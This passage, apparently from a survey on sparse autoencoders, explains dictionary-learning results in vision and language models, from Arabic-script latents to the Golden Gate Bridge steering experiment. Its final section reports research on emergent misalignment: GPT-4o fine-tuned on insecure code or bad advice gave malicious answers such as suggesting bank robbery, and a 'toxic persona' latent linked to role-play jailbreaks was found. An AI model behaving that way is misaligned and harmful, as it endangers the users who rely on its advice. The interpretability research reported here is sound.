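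Fel and colleagues therefore also tested the method on images with known contents. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 objects, and checked how accurately the best single latent indicated whether each object was present. On DINOv2, the best latents were 81 per cent accurate for TopK and 94 per cent for the relaxed archetypal SAE. If all objects are equally common, a latent that never fires would be right 56 to 80 per cent of the time, so TopK had learned less than its accuracy suggests.

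Matching directions may still affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effects of ablating matched latents from separate runs on DINOv2, and reports that the share of pairs with matching effects rises from layer 6 to layer 11. Separate runs may also agree more than a comparison of single latents shows. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that different runs can divide the same small subspace in different ways.

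### Maps and galleries

A map of where a latent is active within an image can show what it responds to when whole images leave this unclear. For example, one latent in an archetypal sparse autoencoder for DINOv2 was active on barbers but not on their clients. We could not have told from its top photographs alone whether it represented barbers or barbershops.

A map of where a latent is active can also mislead. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an archetypal dictionary of 32,000 latents on DINOv2 and ranked the latents by their contribution to several tasks. For segmentation, which labels each part of an image, the top 50 all followed the outlines of objects. For recognising rabbits and several other classes, one of the top three latents was active almost everywhere except on the animal. This latent still depended on the animal, because its activity disappeared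 when the team masked the animal, but its map alone suggests that the network relies on the background. A latent can depend on an object outside the patches where it is active because each token contains information from other patches.

The number of latents can also overstate the number of features. Some directions in this dictionary were nearly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. An autoencoder whose latents are never negative needs two latents to cover both ends of one scale. The directions were also spread over many of DINOv2's 768 neurons, but this is weak evidence of distributed features because averages of activation vectors are likely to be spread out anyway.

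As with random directions, there is a risk of reading too much into a latent's top images, but they can also reveal a mistaken interpretation. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP latent that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then found a DINOv2 latent that was active on the same Brazilian pictures, but its top ImageNet images were lamps. They concluded that DINOv2 has no comparable features for countries, though another dictionary, or a linear probe trained to recognise Brazilian scenes, might have found one.

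Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, replaced galleries with labelled photographs and pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. For each attribute, they found the group of latents whose activity best matched the human labels, then checked whether the group switched on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared. Of the measures they compared, only their own reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from ones with random weights. Larger dictionaries on CLIP and DINOv2 matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, and medium-sized ones gave the best balance.

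## What did the first dictionaries for small language models find?

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and predicts the next token at each position. Most language models are transformers, which keep one vector per token and add to it in each layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and an MLP then passes each token's vector through a row of hidden neurons, much as a digit classifier does with an image. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

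### A transformer with 512 neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons in its MLP. They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens of text, then trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents (expansion factors of 1 to 256), and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096.

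Several members of the team had earlier tried dictionary learning on artificial data and small MNIST models, mostly to find a way to measure whether it had worked. They credit these trials with several improvements to the training method, but they still had no satisfactory measure when they moved on to text. They relied on inspecting latents by hand, along with the reconstruction error and how often each latent fired.

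They had also tried to avoid the problem by training language models whose neurons usually fired alone. This removes superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they considered a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common properties that each call for a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one property, the model predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for two properties, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. This result persuaded the team to leave the model as it was and decompose its activations afterwards.

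### One latent for Arabic script

One of the 4,096 latents responds to Arabic script. This is easy to test because Arabic characters have their own ranges of character codes, so a program can recognise them without human judgement.

Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. The share rises to 98 per cent when the latent's activation is above 5. When the latent is barely active, most of the tokens are not Arabic, but the share is still 25 per cent, about 190 times the normal rate.

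The latent also misses some Arabic text. Over 40 million tokens, its activation correlated at 0.74 with the program's score for Arabic script. It did not fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", where another latent fired instead. When the model splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the latent fires only on the second, and a third latent fires on the first. "Arabic script" is a good description of what activates this latent, but the dictionary uses several latents to represent Arabic script.

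The next test measures the latent's effect on the model's output. The autoencoder was trained only on the MLP's activations, with no information about how the model used them, so sensible effects on the output are separate evidence that the latent matters to the model. In a one-layer transformer these effects are nearly linear, so multiplying the latent's direction by the weights from the neurons to the logits approximates its effect on each token in the vocabulary. The effect was near zero for most tokens, but it was large and positive for a small, separate group of Arabic characters and parts of them.

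Bricken and colleagues checked this by ablating the latent. In the examples they show, ablation made the Arabic tokens less likely and a full stop more likely. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the latent at its highest observed value, and its continuation changed to match the latent's interpretation.

Looking at single neurons would not have revealed this latent. Arabic script appeared in just one neuron's 20 most activating texts, and in only one of those texts. The latent's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a tiny part. It was also the best match for a Hebrew latent. Two languages rarely occur at the same token, so they can share neurons with little interference.

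The team also trained a second transformer from different random starting weights and trained a separate dictionary on it. The activations of one latent in this dictionary correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic latent. Across all latents in the first dictionary, the median correlation with the best match in the second was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

Bricken and colleagues chose the latents for Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) because they were easy to test. The base64 latent had a correlation of only 0.38 with the program's score, which they attribute mostly to the program also accepting other unusual strings. No simple program can check for a property such as "text about fantasy games", so they needed other methods for the rest of the dictionary.

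### Scoring latents and neurons

In the human comparison, one author rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations, because polysemantic neurons often look monosemantic in their top examples. He scored each one out of 14, based on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well the activations and output effects fitted it. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not suggest any interpretation. The gap is large, but all the ratings came from this one author.

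To score more units, the team used a method from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). One language model reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of what activates it. Given only that description, a language model then predicts the neuron's activations on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI applied this to all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. A neuron may score poorly because it is polysemantic, because it responds to something that people have no words for, or because the description is bad.

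Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude write the descriptions and make the predictions, and latents scored clearly higher than neurons. They also tested whether the descriptions fitted the output by having Claude pick out the tokens that a unit made more likely from an equal number of random ones. The descriptions had drawn on the ten tokens that each unit promoted most, so the test used the next 50. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

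These scores depend heavily on which passages are tested. The team deliberately included many passages that activated the unit. When they weighted the passages by their frequency in ordinary text, many latents scored close to zero. This is almost unavoidable for rare latents. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 10,000, and its description matches all of these tokens but also one in 1,000 of the others. Only about 9 per cent of the predicted activations would be correct. Automated scores can also be high for the wrong reason, since latents from a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights had a higher median score than those from the trained one.

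### How much the dictionary explained

When the reconstruction from 4,096 latents replaced the MLP's activations, the loss recovered was 79 per cent. For example, if the model's loss were 3 and removing the MLP layer raised it to 4, using the reconstruction would raise it to 3.21. The dictionary with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5 per cent.

These percentages overstate how much of the layer people can understand. Removing the whole layer does so much damage that any replacement looks good by comparison. Bricken and colleagues reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP. They also expected that explaining the remaining loss would take more and more rare latents, and larger dictionaries kept finding rarer ones. Of the 4,096 latents, 168 never fired on 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired less than once per million tokens. The team excluded both groups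 from the interpretability scores. Among the rest, strong activations fitted the descriptions better than weak ones, which may mean that some directions were slightly wrong.

### The Pythia models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two models with several layers each, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Pythia-410M. They mainly used the residual stream, which has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. An earlier informal report, *Tentatively Found 600 Monosemantic Features in a Small LM*, had claimed more than 600 interpretable latents in one MLP layer of Pythia-70M.

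They compared their latents with four other sets of directions: the axes of the activation space, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions that capture as much variance as possible. ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is as far as possible from a bell curve. A sparse feature is usually zero and occasionally large, so its distribution is far from a bell curve, which makes ICA a strong baseline.

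For the automated scores, GPT-4 wrote a description of each direction from five passages that activated it strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activations on five other passages that activated it strongly and five random ones. The first five latents in one dictionary, in arbitrary order, illustrate the results.

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
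| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| the number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

Most of these descriptions sound clear, but they predict the activations only moderately well, and one does worse than chance. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the latents still scored far higher on average than any of the alternatives. By layer 4, counting from 0, ICA matched them, and in the final layer the latents were barely better than the other directions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later layers may represent more complex properties, or properties best described by their effect on the output, which the scoring method doesn't measure. When the test used only random passages, all the methods scored much lower, but the latents still did best, especially in early layers.

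The axes of the residual stream are a weak baseline because no ReLU acts on them separately, and they scored no higher than random directions. The MLP layers, which do have neurons, allow a fairer comparison. Many MLP latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score, leaving fewer usable latents than the layer had neurons.

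### Changing the answer from one name to another

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents could isolate a particular behaviour. They used indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The right answer is "Bob", or "Vanessa" if that name replaces "Bob" in the first sentence.

The experimenters ran Pythia-410M on both sentences and recorded the latents' activations at every token. They then reran the first sentence, but gave a chosen set of latents their activations from the second. As in the image experiments of Stevens and colleagues, each change moved the activation vector along a latent's direction and left the reconstruction error unchanged. The experimenters measured how far the resulting predictions still were from those for the second sentence using the KL divergence,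 which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. An algorithm used 50 examples of the task to choose the order in which to change the latents.

In layer 11 of the model's 24 layers, changing relatively few latents brought the predictions close to the target. PCA directions needed more and larger changes to get equally close. So did an autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty, which suggests that sparsity was responsible for the advantage. But sparser dictionaries could not get as close to the target even when all their latents were changed, because any information a dictionary fails to reconstruct stays as it was in the first sentence. The result covers one simple task, and the comparison did not include ICA or neurons.

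Other tests suggested that some latents help predict text. One latent in Pythia-70M fired mainly on apostrophes, and ablating it lowered the logit for "s" more than that of any other token, which fits a role in completing words such as "let's". Two other latents responded to apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". Still, the dictionaries lost a lot of information. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by 0.47.

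### Connecting latents to each other

The MNIST project *Learning Interpretable Features with Sparse Auto-Encoders* had connected the latents of neighbouring layers, but its author could not tell what those latents represented. The author then joined others to try the same idea on Pythia-70M. Their December 2023 post, *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*, describes two autoencoders, one for the residual stream just before an MLP layer and one for the MLP's output. They trained a table of weights to predict the activations of the output latents from those of the input latents, with an L1 penalty that kept most of the weights small.

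This time the latents had recognisable meanings, so the weights did too. For one output latent in layer 1, the prediction was

0.26 "former" + 0.23 "old" + 0.10 "young",

where each word stands for the activation of an input latent that responds to it. If "former" has an activation of 9.4, as in one of the published examples, the output latent should have an activation of about 2.4. An equally strong "young" should give 0.94. The output latent did fire on all three words, and more weakly on "young". The team describes it as a weighted OR.

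Another output latent fired on words like "said" only when no quotation came just before them. Its formula was 0.68 times a general latent for "said", minus 0.21 times a latent for "said" after a quotation. The two terms cancel when the second latent is about 3.2 times as active as the first.

These formulas are easy to read, but they describe correlations. The team did not change the input latents to see whether the output latents changed as the formulas predict. The formulas also cover only output latents that a linear prediction fitted well, by a threshold that the post calls "sort of arbitrary". Most latents passed it. Many of those with the worst fit were unusually strong latents that fired on the first few tokens of a text or on its first punctuation mark. The post does not report how sparse the autoencoders were or how well the model still predicted text with the connections in place,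 though readers asked about both. Without those figures, we can't judge from the examples how much of the MLP's computation the formulas capture.

### One neuron and 475 latents

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, wrote a replication that was published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues. He trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and compared the latents' directions with the model's neurons. A single neuron accounted for most of the direction in 4 per cent of latents, two to ten neurons did so in another 4 per cent, and the remaining 92 per cent were spread across more neurons. Many of the latents were interpretable, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder weights, so a large dictionary can contain far fewer distinct latents than its size suggests. Nanda could not work out what the rare latents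 responded to.

Anders (2024), in *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, studied the same relationship starting from the neuron. He used a two-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, and an autoencoder with 32,768 latents, about 30 of which were active on each token. On a few sample stories, using the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss by about 25 per cent, while removing the MLP layer raised it by 115 per cent. The reconstruction therefore recovered about 78 per cent of the loss, close to the figure for the one-layer transformer.

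For each latent, Anders found the neuron with the largest weight in its direction. Most neurons had the largest weight for only a few latents, but neuron 703 had it for 475. These latents responded to such things as "Once upon a time", the moral at the end of a story, moments of excitement, and verbs ending in "-ing". The neuron with the largest weight can still be a small part of the direction. If a direction of length 1 has a weight of 0.2 on neuron 703 and smaller weights on all the others, neuron 703 has the largest weight but accounts for only 4 per cent of the direction's squared length.

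Anders labelled about 100 of these latents with the strongest activations, and 50 that pointed most strongly along neuron 703. He found the first group easier to interpret, although neuron 703 contributed little to them. The count of 475 depends on the dictionary's size, since a smaller one would have had fewer latents to assign. He based his labels on each latent's ten strongest examples, which are weak evidence. When he accidentally gave the autoencoder activations from the model's first layer instead of the second, some latents still seemed to have meaningful top examples. He wondered whether both layers use similar directions, but random directions can have consistent top examples too.

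### Which claims lasted

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) also found that latents were easier to interpret than neurons, using the same kind of automated comparison on 100 randomly chosen latents and 100 neurons from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. However, Chiaburu and colleagues call the evidence on interpretability inconclusive and cite studies that found latents unstable or fragile. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) accepts that learned units score higher on standard tests, but finds that many of them are "neurons in disguise" in transcoders, a related design that imitates a whole MLP layer.

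The claim that latents are better for tracing a model's behaviour has weaker support, because early tests rarely compared them with neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that recent work of this kind still left out MLP neurons as a baseline, so it is unclear how much the autoencoders add.

Researchers still use automated scoring, but they have changed it considerably. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) showed that even GPT-4's highest-confidence descriptions had many errors, and that the neurons had little of the causal effect the descriptions implied. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced five cheaper scores, including one based on changing a latent and testing whether the effect can be interpreted. Their research group,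 EleutherAI, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests latents without describing them. The evaluator sees several passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Ferrando kept the descriptions but had AI agents propose competing ones and test them on new text. This produced better descriptions than writing them in one attempt.

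### What text offered that digits did not

Text has many properties that are rare overall but easy to tell apart when they occur, such as Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64. These properties are therefore more likely to be in superposition than the common strokes and slants of handwritten digits, and they are easier for an autoencoder to separate.

Text also makes it easier to check an interpretation. A program can recognise Arabic characters, and a latent's effect on thousands of possible next tokens shows in detail what the latent does. An MNIST classifier has only ten outputs, and there is no existing list of strokes to compare with its latents.

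The amount of data may have mattered as much as its variety. A property found in 0.13 per cent of examples would appear about 10 million times in 8 billion activation vectors, but only 78 times in 60,000 digits. Bricken and colleagues found that training on more data made their latents sharper and easier to interpret, so the small training set may partly explain the unclear latents in the MNIST projects.

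## What have sparse autoencoders found in large language models?

Bricken and colleagues had tested their method on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, which left open whether it would work on the models that companies sell. In May 2024, an Anthropic team reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that it had trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. A month later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4.

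### Layers, latents and computing power

Training millions of latents takes a lot of compute, so each team concentrated on one layer. Both used the residual stream, which takes less compute because it has fewer dimensions than a row of MLP neurons. It also carries the combined output of all the earlier layers, which should help with features that several layers build together. The Anthropic team chose the middle of the model because it expected to find abstract features there. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected many features but not yet a narrow focus on the next token. Other layers may contain different features.

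The teams also had to divide a computing budget between more latents and longer training. The Anthropic team trained many smaller autoencoders to look for scaling laws, regular relationships that let researchers predict the result of a large run from small ones. They measured the training loss, which is the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty. With the best division of the budget, this loss followed an approximate power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power lowered it by about the same percentage. As the budget grew, the best number of latents increased somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but the team had little confidence that the loss was the best quantity to minimise.

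The team then trained three dictionaries. In each, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations.

| Latents | Share dead | Live latents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A latent counted as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Some latents counted as dead may fire, but too rarely to show up in the sample.

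Gao and colleagues used the TopK rule, which keeps only the K strongest latents on each token. They found that up to 90 per cent of latents died without preventive measures. Training adjusts a latent only when it is active, so a latent that never ranks among the K strongest can't recover.

Two changes largely solved this problem. At the start of training, Gao and colleagues gave each latent the same weights for encoding as for decoding, so that it responded to the vectors it could help to reconstruct. They also added a second term to the loss, which measures how well the dead latents with the strongest readings can reconstruct the remaining error, x − x̂. Training can therefore keep improving a dead latent until it is useful enough to rank among the K strongest. In the 16-million-latent dictionary, only 7 per cent of latents were dead. That left about 15 million live ones, more than in Anthropic's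 nominally larger dictionary.

### How much of GPT-4 the dictionary captured

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 autoencoders. For n latents in total and k active latents per token, the error is

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

An error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activation vector. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the second depends only on k. Taking the logarithms as natural ones, the formula gives these values:

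| Active latents per token | 1 million latents | 16 million latents | Unlimited latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Multiplying the number of latents by 16 removes only about a sixth of the error, and even an unlimited dictionary would leave almost a fifth of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues had not been sure that the error would have a floor. The remaining error may come from noise in the activations, or from structure that a short sum of directions can't represent. The formula holds only when k is small compared with the dimension of the activation vector, because otherwise reconstruction becomes trivial.

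In a series of models built like GPT-4, autoencoders trained on the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error with the same k. Their error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

To measure the effect on predictions, Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place of the real activations. The loss recovered was 98.2 per cent, but this measure uses removal of the residual stream as its baseline. Removing that stream destroys nearly everything the model has computed up to that point, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. They therefore used a second measure, the computing power needed to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstructions. This was 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4, so the same autoencoder that scored 98.2 per cent had caused a large drop in performance.

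A lower error wouldn't necessarily mean better latents either. With unlimited latents and only one active at a time, an autoencoder could give every activation vector its own latent. This would reconstruct the vectors perfectly without explaining them. Gao and colleagues therefore ran other tests, mostly on GPT-2 Small. One measured how widely the effects of ablating a latent spread over the possible next tokens. The effects were as spread out as an equal change to 10 to 14 per cent of the tokens, compared with 60 per cent for an axis of the residual stream. Latents in larger dictionaries generally did better on these tests.

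Describing millions of latents accurately is hard. One latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but OpenAI's automated scoring method, developed for neurons, still gave a high score to a description that covered every use of "stop". The method puts too much weight on including the cases where a latent fires and too little on excluding the others. The problem is worse in larger dictionaries, where latents fire less often and are more specific.

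As a check that needs less computation, Gao and colleagues had a program describe latents as token patterns. For each passage that activates a latent, the program finds the shortest run of tokens that still activates it, then tests which of those tokens it can replace without stopping the activation. For one latent, 97 per cent of the pattern's matches were real activations, but the pattern covered only 56 per cent of the activations. For another, the two figures were 6 and 5 per cent. Such patterns can capture only simple properties, so a low score doesn't show that a latent is meaningless. Still, Gao and colleagues acknowledged that many randomly chosen activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

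### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

One latent in Anthropic's largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on references to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. On the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article, this latent had the highest average activation of all in every language tested, including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The latent therefore probably detects more than the English name.

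No simple program can recognise every reference to a bridge, so the Anthropic team asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 passages that activated the latent. The scale ran from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clear match. The passages with strong activations matched the description well. Three other latents gave similar results, but the team had picked all four because they were easy to interpret. The ratings also don't show how often a latent fails to activate when it should, which the team found harder to measure.

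To test how the latent affects the output, the team fixed it at ten times its highest observed activation while Sonnet answered questions. Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Fixing a latent for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

As with the Arabic latent in the one-layer transformer, the effects on the output are separate evidence for the interpretations. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, and the latents were inactive in these conversations before the team intervened. The tests therefore show how the directions can affect the output, but not how the model normally uses them. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise say in their survey that a controlled edit supports a causal claim about the edit itself, but that explaining the model's ordinary computation requires further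 evidence.

### Errors, addition and sadness

Code allows more precise tests because it is clear whether a line contains an error. One latent fired on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in three programming languages. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general detector of typing errors. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs. When the team set the latent to three times its maximum, Sonnet produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, Sonnet predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. With the latent still negative and one change to the prompt, Sonnet rewrote the code correctly, although this result depended on the prompt's exact wording.

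Another latent responded to functions that add numbers. It fired on a function called "bar" when "bar" performed addition, but not when it performed multiplication. It also fired when "bar" only called another function that did the adding, so it tracked what the function did and not just the plus sign in its definition. The team then gave Sonnet a function that multiplies its inputs and asked for the result with 1 and 2. Sonnet normally answered 2, but with the addition latent fixed at five times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

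The team also studied latents that were already active, which comes closer to the model's ordinary computation. In a digit classifier with one hidden layer, a neuron's contribution to an output is exactly its activation times an outgoing weight. Many layers follow the middle of Sonnet, so the team used an approximation. For latent i, with activation zᵢ and direction dᵢ, the attribution is

zᵢ(g · dᵢ),

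where g, the gradient, gives the rate at which the output would change for a small movement along each dimension of the residual stream. In the team's case studies, these attributions had a correlation of 0.8 with the effects of actually ablating the latents.

In one prompt, John said he wanted to be alone, and the text ended with "John feels". The team looked for latents that made "sad" more likely than "happy" as the next word. Of the two with the largest effects, one responded to a need to be alone and the other to sadness. The sadness latent was active on "John feels", so Sonnet had already begun to infer his mood from what he said. The team also ranked latents by average activation, excluding some that responded to the start of the text. The latent for needing to be alone also came first in this ranking, but the next two responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word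 "alone", and were less helpful for explaining the prediction.

The team checked whether latents in the residual stream simply copy neurons from earlier layers, which would make the autoencoder unnecessary. For 82 per cent of the latents in a random sample from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. The team also examined 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand, and found that the neurons more often responded to several unrelated contexts. Automated comparisons also favoured the latents.

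### Why some concepts get a latent

Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in its largest dictionary. To find out what determined whether a concept had a latent, the team tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, the team gave Sonnet a short phrase naming it and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet described what activated each latent, and a person judged whether any description specifically indicated the concept.

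Whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept depended strongly on how often the concept appeared in the training text. The chance rose above 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For a dictionary with 12 million live latents, that is about one appearance in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

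Some of the latents that a larger dictionary adds are for subjects that smaller dictionaries miss. For example, the team found a group of earthquake latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent in the two larger dictionaries but not in the smallest. Others come from feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones.

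However, the autoencoders were trained on text much like Sonnet's own training text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rare concept lacks a latent because Sonnet represents it poorly or because the autoencoder was trained on too few examples of it. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

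The need for rare examples also limits how large a useful dictionary can be. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth for GPT-4, where each doubling of the dictionary required about 57 per cent more tokens before the error stopped falling. They pointed out that this slower growth can't continue forever, because the number of tokens that each latent learns from would approach zero.

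### Open collections

Outside researchers can't train autoencoders on GPT-4 or Claude because they have no access to the activations. They can train them on models with public weights, but doing so takes a lot of compute, so several groups have released trained autoencoders. Gao and colleagues published theirs for GPT-2 Small, along with a viewer for the latents of the large GPT-4 autoencoder. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of autoencoders for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of its open model Gemma 2. Llama Scope is a similar collection for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B.

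*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's much broader follow-up collection, which covers Gemma 3 models in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

| Type | Models | Layers | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | all five | every layer | about 16,000 or 256,000 |
| Larger range of sparse autoencoders | all five | four selected layers | about 16,000 to 1 million |
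| Transcoders | all five | every layer | about 16,000 or 256,000 |
| Crosscoders | all five | four layers together | about 64,000 to 1 million |
| Cross-layer transcoders | the two smallest | all layers together | about 256,000 or 512,000 |

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 has separate autoencoders for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer, but only the residual stream has dictionaries with a million latents. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers, so it can represent a feature spread over those layers. Google DeepMind also adapted a version of every dictionary to the chat model by training it on that model's own responses to users' prompts. Some settings have several copies with different random starting weights, so researchers can check whether a latent recurs. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets readers explore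 latents from the 27-billion-parameter model in a web browser.

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. It encodes the input vector as a few active latents, then decodes them into the prediction. This makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another. Suppose latent i in an early layer has activation zᵢ and adds the direction dᵢ to the residual stream, and latent j in a later layer has encoder weights eⱼ. With the attention patterns and the model's rescaling of vectors held fixed, latent i directly contributes zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) to latent j's value before its activation function. An attribution graph draws latents as points and their contributions as arrows from input to output. McDougall and colleagues say Anthropic's work with cross-layer transcoders has provided new ways to understand jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round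 a model's safeguards, and written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. But the arrows describe the transcoder, which only approximates the MLP, so researchers still have to test the graph by intervening in the real model.

### A persona behind bad advice

Most of the examples from Claude 3 Sonnet concern things one would expect a large model to represent. OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to help explain a result that had surprised researchers. An earlier team had trained GPT-4o further on examples of insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad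 advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

Wang and colleagues looked for latents that had changed during the extra training. They used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, which was trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o as the model processed text from its original training data. They asked the model 44 questions before and after the extra training, and selected the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. To test which of these affected behaviour, they added each latent's direction to the activations of the original model and counted the malicious answers. They limited the strength of the added direction so that at most 10 per cent of the answers became incoherent. Ten latents had strong effects.

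The most influential of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues called "toxic persona", was active on speech by morally dubious characters in the original training text. In chats, it was active on attempts to bypass the model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. None of them was specific to insecure code or to a subject such as health.

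Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers. This result alone is limited evidence, because the team had chosen the ten latents from 1,000 for having such an effect. Subtracting the direction from models that had become misaligned reduced their malicious answers, which is stronger evidence. The rise in the latent's activation also distinguished every misaligned model in the experiments from every aligned one.

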